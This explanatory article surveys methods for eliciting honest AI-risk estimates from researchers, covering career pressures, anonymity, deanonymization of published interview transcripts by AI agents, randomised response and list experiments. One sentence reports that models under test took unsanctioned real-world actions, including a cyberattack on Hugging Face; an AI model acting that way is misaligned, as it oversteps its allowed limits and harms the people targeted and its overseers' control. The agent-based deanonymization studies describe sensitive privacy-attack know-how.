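# Eliciting sincere AI risk judgments despite career and reputational incentives

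## Why might AI researchers not say in public what they believe about risk?

AI researchers are among the main sources on how dangerous AI may become, and governments, journalists and investors quote their estimates. But what researchers say about danger can also affect their jobs, shareholdings, grants or reputation among colleagues, so their public statements are an uncertain guide to what they believe. A researcher's *sincere judgment* is what they would say about a risk if the answer had no effect on their career, standing or influence. Survey designers, economists and forecasters have developed several ways to elicit such judgments, some of them originally for other sensitive subjects such as drug use.

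The problem reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to reporters "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people voice fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) published his full statement.

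Coxon made two claims, one about what insiders believe and one about how they talk to reporters. Replies from other insiders, collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), mostly support the first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI behave as intended) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and previously at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described a government-commissioned report of significant safety concerns among staff at leading labs.

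The second claim has less support. Coxon's post gives no names, dates or wording for the private remarks, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the same people told the press. Fortune (2026) quoted two journalists, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who complained more generally that Coxon had offered no specific instances and no non-public information. The people who replied were also self-selected, since a colleague who thinks the fear is overblown has little reason to reply to a viral resignation post. Hubinger and Wang wrote under their own names while still employed, which counts somewhat against the idea that insiders are afraid to speak. The pressure may be weaker than Coxon suggests, or his post may have reduced it for a few days.

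Senior AI researchers may give higher estimates of catastrophic risk when nobody can trace the answer to them than when a newspaper prints their names, but this is a hypothesis that should be tested. Sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). If the sceptics are right, researchers should instead sound calmer in private than in public.

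### Pressures towards reticence and towards alarm

Researchers may keep quiet out of principled loyalty to their employer. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes Coxon's argument that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to hold back in public, since alarming statements might handicap the company they trust most. Researchers may also worry about seeming to speak for the firm. Wang said she was writing in a personal capacity, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and whose thread Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

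Researchers may also stay quiet to protect their pay. AI companies pay staff partly in equity that *vests*, meaning that employees own it only after staying for a set time. Those whose jobs end sooner usually lose the unvested part. Anthropic was preparing a share listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, so individual employees had large sums at stake. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% higher chance of humanity surviving. Coxon's loss is better evidence of sincerity because he bore it, while Thomas had only said he would. But it is evidence of Coxon's own fear, not of what his former bosses believe.

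Contracts can also restrict criticism directly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them.

Fear of ridicule is harder to document, though Coxon's phrase about wanting to sound sensible suggests it. Because human extinction is a subject from films, a scientist who raises it in an interview may look unserious. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that many prominent researchers signed in 2023, acknowledges that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

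Attention is one pressure towards alarm. Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's announcement within about a day, and few papers on pretraining attract that much attention. Grants are another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants and nonprofit groups that pressed leading institutions to treat AI as a threat to human existence, and that the money created a pipeline of people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Much of this probably works by selection, with donors paying people who were already worried. Those people are sincere, so no technique for eliciting honesty will correct for their overrepresentation in a sample.

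Researchers can also find it hard to say they think the risk is low when their peers are worried. An employee of a safety organisation who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand has to say so to colleagues who have built careers on a higher estimate. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which drew on conversations with specialists in the field, found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected, and noted that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in conversations over lunch.

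Sceptics most often cite a commercial motive for overstating risk. Saying that a system might end civilisation implies that it is also capable enough to do a company's office work, and investors may draw that conclusion. Coxon anticipated the charge and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That rules out the motive in his case, but people who still hold shares may have it.

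These pressures vary by person and audience, so there is little reason to expect them to cancel out. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the stated concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI rather than with extinction. A lecturer among such colleagues who privately fears extinction may not say so, and a member of a safety group may likewise hide doubts about the risk. Adding or subtracting the same ten points from every public estimate therefore would not reveal what researchers believe.

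### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

*Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly stating a view other than one's own because of social or professional pressure. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. For example, ten of the twelve people in an office might be tired of going for drinks every Friday. Each of the ten still turns up and says how nice it is, which is preference falsification. Each also sees eleven colleagues apparently enjoying themselves and concludes that hardly anyone else is bored, which is pluralistic ignorance, so the drinks continue.

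Either condition can occur alone. Everyone in a department may flatter its head while knowing that the others are flattering too. Coxon's account resembles the flattering department more than the Friday drinks. If he hears senior people voice fear, and if Wang is right that the view is common among her peers, then the staff of these labs already know what their colleagues think, and only outsiders don't. Pluralistic ignorance would be more likely among people who seldom discuss the subject, such as researchers scattered across universities. The Center for AI Safety had something like it in mind when it wrote that its statement should create *common knowledge* of how many experts share the concern, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it.

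### Differences that are not insincerity

A researcher with no settled belief about the risk can give two different answers to what sounds like the same question without hiding anything. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, replying to Hubinger, said "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", while describing the pace of development as frankly terrifying. Someone this unsure might tell a reporter 2% and a friend 15% in the same week, and neither figure would be a lie.

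Other gaps between researchers' statements come from differences in the question. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Coxon's warning concerned the end of the 2020s, while Hubinger's estimate covers a full decade. Hubinger also said that he considers today's models low risk and fears later ones that could repeatedly improve themselves. He could honestly give opposite answers to a reporter who asks whether AI is dangerous and a colleague who asks about 2035. Coxon used the word "could", which fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Even small changes in wording affect the answers. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome and 10% for a question that specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

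Researchers also change their minds, and they had reason to in 2026. In the months before Coxon's resignation, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A researcher who sounded relaxed in a spring interview and frightened in September may have been sincere both times, having read the incident reports in between.

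An experiment can distinguish falsification, where people misstate what they believe, from most other reasons that public and private answers differ. The surveyor asks similar people the same question in the same week and randomly assigns them to answer either under their own name or anonymously. Wording and date then cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Uncertainty alone would spread out the answers in both groups without shifting either average relative to the other, although people with no firm number are probably also the easiest to influence.

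### The 82% poll

Fear of professional consequences seems to keep many AI workers quiet even inside their companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), published in October on the technology site Tech.co, reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

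The 82% figure comes from a survey that Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published on its own blog. Such an agency benefits when journalists repeat its figures, which is a reason to look closely at the sampling, though not proof of error. No public register of AI workers exists from which a pollster could draw names at random, so the 82% describes only the people who answered. The rate among all AI workers could be well above or below that, and the figure is even weaker evidence about senior researchers at the leading labs. The survey question was also broader than the headline. It covered silence about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who once did not object to a flattering benchmark slide would count. Staying silent in a meeting is also different from telling the public something one does not believe.

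Movchan's poll shows only that some people who work on AI say they have held back, and that the reasons they give are what one would expect from how the industry pays and hires. It does not show whether AI firms are worse than other workplaces. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* cites a poll by Writer, a seller of AI software, in which three in ten ordinary employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally. But the two results can't be compared directly, because Writer asked whether people felt safe, while Movchan asked whether they had ever kept quiet, and many more people will say yes to a question about whether something has ever happened. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has a better-defined population for its own anonymous survey, which admits only employees of six frontier developers and recruits through what it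 calls verified entry points to check that respondents work there.

A small study outside the AI industry illustrates how people hold back. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Levin (2026) examined a management consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer in the same session. In 20% to 41% of the 44 interviews, depending on how high a rating had to be to count as favourable, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a substantive concern. Some of that is ordinary mixed feeling, since a person can rate a manager four out of five and still have a complaint. Even so, the same employees gave different impressions in the survey and the interview.

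### Paying for an honest probability

Financial incentives can encourage honesty as well as discourage it. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probability they actually hold. The best-known one, which comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, uses squared error. Suppose a researcher privately thinks there is a 10% chance that a checkable event, such as a government-ordered shutdown of an AI model, will happen next year. The rule pays $100 minus $100 times the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

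| Reported probability | Payment if it does not happen | Payment if it happens | Average payment, given a true belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $99.96 | $3.96 | $90.36 |
| 10% | $99.00 | $19.00 | $91.00 |
| 30% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $87.00 |

Whatever a forecaster believes, the honest report has the highest expected payment. Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects to lose $100 × (*p* − *q*)² compared with reporting *q*. Economists call a scheme *incentive-compatible* when honest answers give the best expected payoff under stated assumptions. The main assumptions here are that the forecaster cares about the average payment and that nothing outside the scheme rewards a different answer. A rule that looks just as fair can reward a dishonest report. If the deduction were $100 times the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring, a researcher who believes 10%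 would expect $82 for saying 10% and $90 for saying zero.

The table also shows that the incentive is weak. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but reports 2% loses, on average, 64 cents on a $100 prize, or $64 on a $10,000 prize. That is too little to matter to someone with unvested shares in an AI company. The rule also works only if someone can check the outcome and the forecaster is around to collect, and neither would be true after human extinction.

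Other methods make honesty less risky. The simplest is to hide the speaker's identity. Nobody, including the surveyor, can link an *anonymous answer* to the person who gave it. With a *confidential answer*, the surveyor can make the link but promises not to disclose it, and an *attributed answer* appears with its author's name. Anonymity and confidentiality help only if respondents trust them. Levin found that employees were more guarded when they thought the listening arrangement was less legitimate. If respondents lack that trust, a surveyor can mask their answers, for instance by having each person privately roll a die that decides whether they answer truthfully, so no single reply reveals what that person believes. Another method is to ask about colleagues. Researchers can estimate what share of their department would put the risk above 10% without revealing their own view, and comparing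 these estimates with the department's real answers would reveal any pluralistic ignorance. Economists have also designed rewards for honest answers to questions with no checkable outcome, but these rely on stronger assumptions. Some of what insiders know, such as the result of an internal test, is of little use without details that identify the source, so anyone who discloses it needs protection from retaliation.

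## Does anonymity make people more candid?

People tend to admit more when nobody can connect an answer to them. How much more depends on how well the surveyor conceals their identities and whether they believe their identities are concealed. Surveys advertised as anonymous differ widely on both.

### Who could unmask a respondent

Besides attributed, confidential and anonymous answers, there are *pseudonymous* ones, which appear under an invented name that the author keeps using, as on an internet forum. The four types differ in who could identify the respondent.

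| Type of answer | Example | Who could identify the person |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed | A researcher gives a newspaper an estimate under their own name | Everyone |
| Pseudonymous | A researcher posts an estimate from a forum account with an invented name | The forum's operator, and readers who piece together details from other posts |
| Confidential | A surveyor keeps a list of names and answers but publishes only averages | The surveyor, and anyone who steals the list or gets a court to order its release |
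| Anonymous | Staff drop unsigned paper forms into a box | Nobody, provided the answers contain no clues |

Many surveys described as anonymous are only confidential, because surveyors need to know who has replied so that they can send reminders to everyone else. They often track replies by study number on paper and by e-mail address online. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation*, a collection of advice for survey designers, warns that full anonymity is difficult to achieve. People who fear being traced may refuse to take part, skip sensitive questions or alter their answers, according to *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*. Only altering an answer is lying, but frightened employees who don't respond also distort the survey's average.

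Surveys of AI company staff, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of six developers, are also hard to make anonymous because somebody usually has to learn who respondents are to confirm that they work at one of the companies. One organisation could check employment and hand out unlabelled one-use codes while another collects the answers, but respondents would then have to trust the two not to share their records.

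### Working out who answered

A survey answer with no name attached can still identify the respondent if its other details fit only one person. Suppose a surveyor publishes a spreadsheet of responses from a laboratory with 400 employees, listing each respondent's team, seniority, country and estimate of the risk. One row reads "interpretability, senior, Switzerland, 40%". The interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, has 24 members. Six of them are senior, and only one of those six works in Switzerland. Anyone with a staff directory or a few hours to search LinkedIn could work out who gave that estimate.

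A respondent's team, seniority and country can together identify them, even if no single column does. Ten teams, four seniority levels and eight countries make 320 possible combinations, and if the 400 employees were distributed among them at random, about 115 would have a combination to themselves. In practice, staff are clustered, so a junior engineer at headquarters may share a combination with thirty others. Senior people in small offices are easier to identify, and outsiders most want their views. The surveyor can protect them by deleting the seniority column, but then readers can't see whether senior staff are more worried than junior staff.

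Group results can also reveal individual answers. If all three senior researchers in an office answer above 50%, their manager learns what each of them thinks, even without knowing which response is whose. Publishing a list of participants carries a similar risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed 51 experts on safety practices, and its *New Survey* names the 33 who agreed to be listed as participants. If all 51 had agreed with a proposal, readers would have known how each of the 33 answered.

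Comments in a respondent's own words put anonymity at greater risk than numerical answers do. In December 2025 Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, and published the transcripts. The interviewees included 125 scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 transcripts in which a scientist mentioned a published work and had an AI agent search the web for each work. The agent found the work in six cases, which narrowed the interviewee down to its authors, and some of the works were theses with only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

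Later attacks on the same transcripts had similar results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11, and a manual check supported nine of those identifications. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports a search of all 1,250 transcripts, in which the AI initially named a person for 61. Neither study had a list of true identities to check against, so the success rates are uncertain.

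When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their remarks "won't be personally attributed to you". AI researchers publish a lot and describe their projects in distinctive terms, so their written comments in a risk survey could expose them in much the same way. The danger also grows after publication, because people will be able to use better search tools on transcripts already online.

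### Experiments on sensitive questions

Testing whether anonymity makes people more honest requires knowing the truth about them. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave 155 undergraduates a questionnaire under either anonymity or confidentiality, and had independent evidence about cheating for 79 of them. Of the students who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity. Telling some students that cheating was common and others that it was rare made no difference.

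The sample was only 79 people, so an even split would have put at most about 40 cheaters in each condition. Still, a 49-point gap is hard to attribute to chance unless the groups were tiny. About a quarter of the cheaters did not admit it even when anonymous.

Promises of confidentiality seem to increase candor much less than anonymity does. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that stronger assurances did not improve survey response in general and improved it only slightly when the questions were sensitive. This is compatible with what Ong and Weiss found, since a surveyor who makes a stronger promise still has respondents' names, which an anonymous survey does not collect. Someone surveying AI researchers would probably gain more by not collecting names than by adding a paragraph about data protection.

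*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed research on subjects such as illicit drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. Respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Anonymity helps mainly with the repercussions. Letting people fill in the form themselves helps with the embarrassment, and they report more sexual partners that way than when an interviewer asks.

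Even both together do not always produce truthful answers. Typical surveys have put smoking rates up to nine percentage points below what biological tests show, and people underreport such habits even in anonymous surveys. Some may doubt the promise of anonymity, and others may prefer not to admit the habit to themselves. This is one reason survey designers also use randomness to mask individual answers.

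Anonymity can also make people careless. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), Lelkes and colleagues described three studies in which complete anonymity sometimes led college students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but consistently made their answers less accurate. The proposed explanation is that people put in less effort when nobody can hold them to account. That could matter a good deal for a question about catastrophic risk, since estimating a probability takes more thought than remembering whether one cheated.

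These experiments are an imperfect guide to AI researchers for another reason. Experimenters can sometimes verify whether someone cheated, and nearly everyone finds cheating more embarrassing to admit than to deny. But nobody can verify what a researcher believes about extinction, and which answer is embarrassing depends on the people around them. If anonymous estimates were higher than attributed ones, that would be consistent with researchers holding back in public, but it would not show that the higher estimates accurately reported their beliefs.

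### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers gave quite different answers to similar questions in two surveys, one from 2020 and one from 2021. Rob Bensinger, who ran the later survey in May 2021, suspected that researchers give lower estimates of AI risk in public than they believe. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff tend to be very pessimistic about AI. He argued that calling a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds scientific, while calling it likely makes a person sound like a crank.

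Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was 40% and the median 30%. The other asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research. The mean answer was 30% and the median 20%.

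For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) sent a longer questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23%, and the median was 10%. Answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full results.

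Neither survey published respondents' names. Bensinger removed them before publication, which means he could link at least some answers to people. Those answers were therefore confidential rather than anonymous. He posted each reply as a separate row, in random order, with the respondent's comments and, if given, their employer. Carlier and colleagues published only summary figures and did not say in their write-up whether they could link answers to people. One respondent later recalled, but was not sure, that the survey was anonymised.

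Anonymity is therefore a poor explanation for Bensinger's higher numbers, since his respondents were, if anything, more exposed. The definitions also make the gap harder to explain. Carlier and colleagues counted misuse of AI and wars made worse by it, as well as AI systems that fail to do what people want, and this broader definition should have produced higher estimates. But not everyone understood it the same way. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include catastrophes that a well-designed AI would have prevented.

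Part of the gap comes from who answered. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Their mean answer to the question about AI not doing what people want was 80%. Without those five, the overall mean falls from 40% to about 35% and the median stays at 30%, so MIRI staff alone do not account for the gap. Some MIRI staff may also have left the employer blank.

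The answer format probably mattered too. Bensinger let people type any probability, while Carlier and colleagues gave them a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high. The surveys may also have attracted different kinds of respondents, since 38% of the people Bensinger approached replied, compared with 56% in the other survey.

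There is a little direct evidence of reticence. One respondent to the 2020 survey wrote afterwards that it had felt awkward to enter 65% where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, though they entered it anyway. They had also noticed that they gave unusually low estimates when talking to people whom high numbers might put off. But this is one person's recollection, and it concerned how soon AI would arrive as well as how dangerous it would be.

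Another of Bensinger's results is a reason to be cautious about reports of what insiders privately think. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In his survey four years later, 11 of the 19 people who roughly fitted that description (58%) did so. The sample was small, and opinion may have shifted in the meantime. Still, Bensinger knew the field well and seems to have overestimated how worried its researchers were. Coxon could have made the same mistake about the executives he described.

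Many respondents also had no firm estimate to conceal. One told Bensinger that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move their answer by tens of percentage points, and another had spent about three minutes on the question.

### Exaggerating without a name

The main objection to anonymous surveys is that respondents can still use them to influence people. Anonymity protects their careers and standing, but the surveyor will still publish an average that politicians may quote. A researcher who wants strict regulation can answer 90% while believing 30%, and one who fears regulation can answer 1%. Neither will have to defend the figure. Bensinger mentioned another motive for giving a low number: the fear that alarming numbers could cause a panic and push countries into racing each other.

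A few people can have a large effect on a small survey. In Bensinger's data, 43 respondents gave a single number for the chance that AI would fail to do what people want, and five of them answered 10%. If those five had answered 100%, the mean would have risen from 40% to 51% and the median from 30% to 50%. If the five most worried respondents had answered zero, the mean would have dropped to 29% and the median to 22%. Statisticians often prefer the median because one extreme answer barely moves it, but these answers were so spread out that changing five could move it a lot. Surveys of thousands of published AI researchers are harder to sway, unless many respondents want to push the result in the same direction.

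Defenders of anonymous surveys reply that surveyors can check answers against each other. Carlier and colleagues asked about catastrophe within 50 years as well as at any time, and anyone who gives the shorter period a higher probability is contradicting themselves. A surveyor can also ask what respondents are doing about their pensions, or what they expect to happen next year. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 90% would normally expect some serious incidents before then.

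Such checks catch inattention and clumsy exaggeration, but not a careful exaggerator who answers every question as a more frightened colleague would. They can also cast suspicion on honest people. Five of Bensinger's 43 respondents gave a higher probability of disaster from too little safety research than from AI not doing what people want. Four of the five left comments explaining these answers, which would seem mistaken if the purpose of safety research is to make AI do what people want. One explanation was that a massive research effort might also prevent failures of cooperation between people.

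Comparing groups with different interests does not show whether respondents are candid either. The six respondents who gave OpenAI as their employer put the average chance of AI failing to do what people want at 21%, compared with 80% for the five from MIRI. Each group may have slanted its answers to suit its employer, but people also tend to join organizations whose views they already share.

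## Can an answer be hidden even from the people running the survey?

A surveyor can use chance to hide what each respondent believes and still estimate what the whole group believes. This protects respondents even if the surveyor knows their names, breaks a promise of confidentiality or has to hand the records to a court. Cryptographers have worked on the related problem of how people can prove they work at a particular company without revealing who they are.

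### Randomised response

*Randomised response* is a survey method that uses chance to keep any single answer from revealing a person's view. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for questions that people tend to evade. In his version, everyone belongs to one of two groups, which might be researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% and everyone else. The interviewee spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" could come from a member of either group.

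The interviewer knows the probability *p* that the spinner points to A, and can use it to estimate the share π of people who belong to A. The share who say yes is λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*), so π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1). Setting *p* to 1 makes this a direct question. If *p* is one half, the formula divides by zero because the answers contain no information about π.

Forced response is easier to explain to respondents. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) credits it to Robert Boruch and Richard Morton. Suppose a surveyor asks 200 laboratory staff whether they put the chance of extinction above 10%. Each person privately tosses two coins. Those who get two heads say yes and those who get two tails say no, whatever they believe. Everyone else answers truthfully. On average, 50 people are forced to say yes, 50 are forced to say no, and 100 answer truthfully.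 If 80 people (40%) say yes, about 50 of those answers were forced and the other 30 came from the 100 people answering truthfully, so the estimated share is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. With these odds, the method is mathematically the same as Warner's spinner with *p* set to 75%.

The disguise is only partial. In this example, 60 of the 200 staff hold the view and about 45 of them say yes, along with about 35 of the other 140. A manager who saw that someone had said yes should therefore raise the probability that this person holds the view from 30% to 56%. A yes is far from proof, but a nervous employee may not find that reassuring.

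Masking also makes the result less precise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) / 0.5, or about 6.9 percentage points. For a direct question that everyone answered honestly, it would be √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The masked survey would need about 914 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 200. With 200 people, the masked survey's 95% range runs from roughly 16% to 44%. For a team of 24, the standard error would be about 20 points, so the surveyor could say almost nothing about how teams differ.

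Respondents also have to follow the instructions, and some dislike giving a false yes just because of how the coins landed. If a fifth of the people who tossed two heads said no instead, the share of yes answers would fall from 40% to 35%, and the estimate would drop from 30% to 20%.

### List experiments and the crosswise model

In a *list experiment*, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. The surveyor randomly divides the 200 staff into two groups of 100. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other sees the same four plus "I put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%". If the average count is 2.0 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, the difference of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% agree with the extra statement. This assumes that people report their totals truthfully and that the extra statement does not change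 their answers to the others (Chupilkin, 2026, *Hidden Topics*).

The choice of harmless statements matters because anyone who agrees with all five statements has to answer "five", which reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. If half of the staff agree with each harmless statement, independently of the rest, about one person in sixteen agrees with all four. Statements with obvious answers protect people even less. Chupilkin used list experiments to look for hidden attitudes in AI models, and his harmless statements were two facts and two falsehoods, including that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat. This let him check that the models were not just giving higher counts for longer lists. But nearly every human would agree with exactly two of the four, so an answer of "three" would reveal that the person agrees with the sensitive statement.

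List experiments are also very imprecise, because ordinary variation in people's answers to the other statements, such as the one about cycling, adds noise to the estimate. With the four fifty-fifty statements, the standard error for 200 staff would be about 15 percentage points. Matching the precision of a direct survey of 200 would take around 4,200 people. Better-chosen statements would reduce that number, but *Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud, 2025) also describes list experiments as substantially less precise than direct questions.

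In the *crosswise model*, the respondent considers a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday falls between January and March, and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. This avoids both counting and forced answers. If the harmless answer is yes with probability *q*, and a share *s* of people say "the same", the estimated share who hold the sensitive view is (*s* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1). This is Warner's formula with a birthday in place of a spinner. About a quarter of birthdays fall in those three months, so if 60% of staff say "the same", the estimate is (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.50 − 1) = 30%. The standard error is again 6.9 points. The surveyor must not be able to look up the harmless fact, which is a reason to ask about a parent's birthday rather than the employee's own.

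The crosswise model has an advantage when respondents are under pressure in opposite directions, as they are on AI risk, because neither of its answers, "the same" or "different", is the safe one. In the forced-response version, a worried researcher at a company that plays down the danger can always protect themselves by saying no, and a sceptic at a safety organisation can do the same by saying yes.

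### Tests against the truth

Masked questions often produce higher figures than direct ones. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found that the rate of cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates was almost three times as high in a list experiment as when they were asked directly. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, found that people in Chile underreported their discomfort with gay individuals by 15 to 23 points when asked directly. Higher figures may reflect more honest answers, but they can also arise because the method confuses people, and a comparison with direct answers can't show which explanation is right.

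Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, set up a test in which they knew how many people had lied. They analysed answers from 6,152 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some participants privately predicted the roll of an online die and received a $2 bonus if they said they had been right. Only a sixth should have been right, so the researchers could work out how many had cheated from the number of extra claims. Others received the bonus for saying they had rolled a six. The researchers had a record of these rolls, so they could identify each cheat. They then asked everyone whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three masked ones.

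In the prediction game, about 25% of players cheated. The direct question, the forced-response version and a version that sent some people to an unrelated question all produced estimates below 5%. The crosswise model came closest, at a little over 15%. But Höglinger and Jann found that it detected only 28% of the cheats and wrongly counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Because there were three times as many honest players as cheats, these false positives made up roughly half of the crosswise estimate.

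The game with recorded rolls made the same flaw easier to see. About 5% of players cheated, and the direct question gave almost exactly that figure, probably because players realised that the researchers could check. The crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points, with a false-positive rate of 11.9%. The forced-response estimate was slightly negative, which Höglinger and Jann read as a sign that some people had ignored an instruction to give the incriminating answer. Around 70% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. Fewer did so under any of the masks, possibly because a mask can also protect someone who wants to lie, but the differences were not clearly larger than chance.

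Careless or confused answers could explain the false positives. Someone who picks "the same" or "different" at random pulls the crosswise estimate towards 50%. If nobody has a trait and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 10%. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* describes earlier work by Höglinger and Diekmann that fits this explanation. They asked about receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, which almost nobody in the sample should have reported. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%, while direct questions gave figures close to zero.

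Supporters of the crosswise model accept that random answers are a problem but do not think they account for all of its higher estimates. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) tried to separate the effect of random answers from that of more honest ones, and reported evidence that the method does reduce socially desirable answers. Statisticians have also tried to correct for random answers, as in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024). Höglinger and Jann cite a review of randomised response studies from 1965 to 2000, mostly done in person or on paper, which found that the technique gave more valid results than direct questions on average, though results varied widely between studies. Online studies since then have mostly been disappointing, and a survey of AI researchers would almost certainly be online.

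### When masking would help a risk survey

Masking makes sense when many people would lie if asked directly but answer honestly if their answers were masked. For the 200 laboratory staff, even masking that made everyone honest would reduce the typical error only if more than about a fifth of those who hold the view would otherwise deny it. Below that share, the noise from masking adds more error than the honest answers remove. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold falls to about one in fifteen, so masking suits large surveys of published researchers better than small surveys of safety teams.

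A direct question works better than masking when the group is small, the topic is not very sensitive, or hardly anyone holds the view. In the last case, a few confused answers can produce most of the result, so masking would be a poor way to find out whether 2% or 5% of researchers think extinction is nearly certain.

Masking also gives more influence to people who exaggerate on purpose. Suppose ten of the 200 staff do not put the risk above 10% but want the published figure to be high. In a direct survey, their ten false answers raise the figure by 5 points. Under forced response, they can say yes whatever the coins show, which raises the figure by 7.5 points on average because the formula doubles every deviation. In the list experiment, just five people given the longer list would add 15 points by reporting "five" instead of a typical "two".

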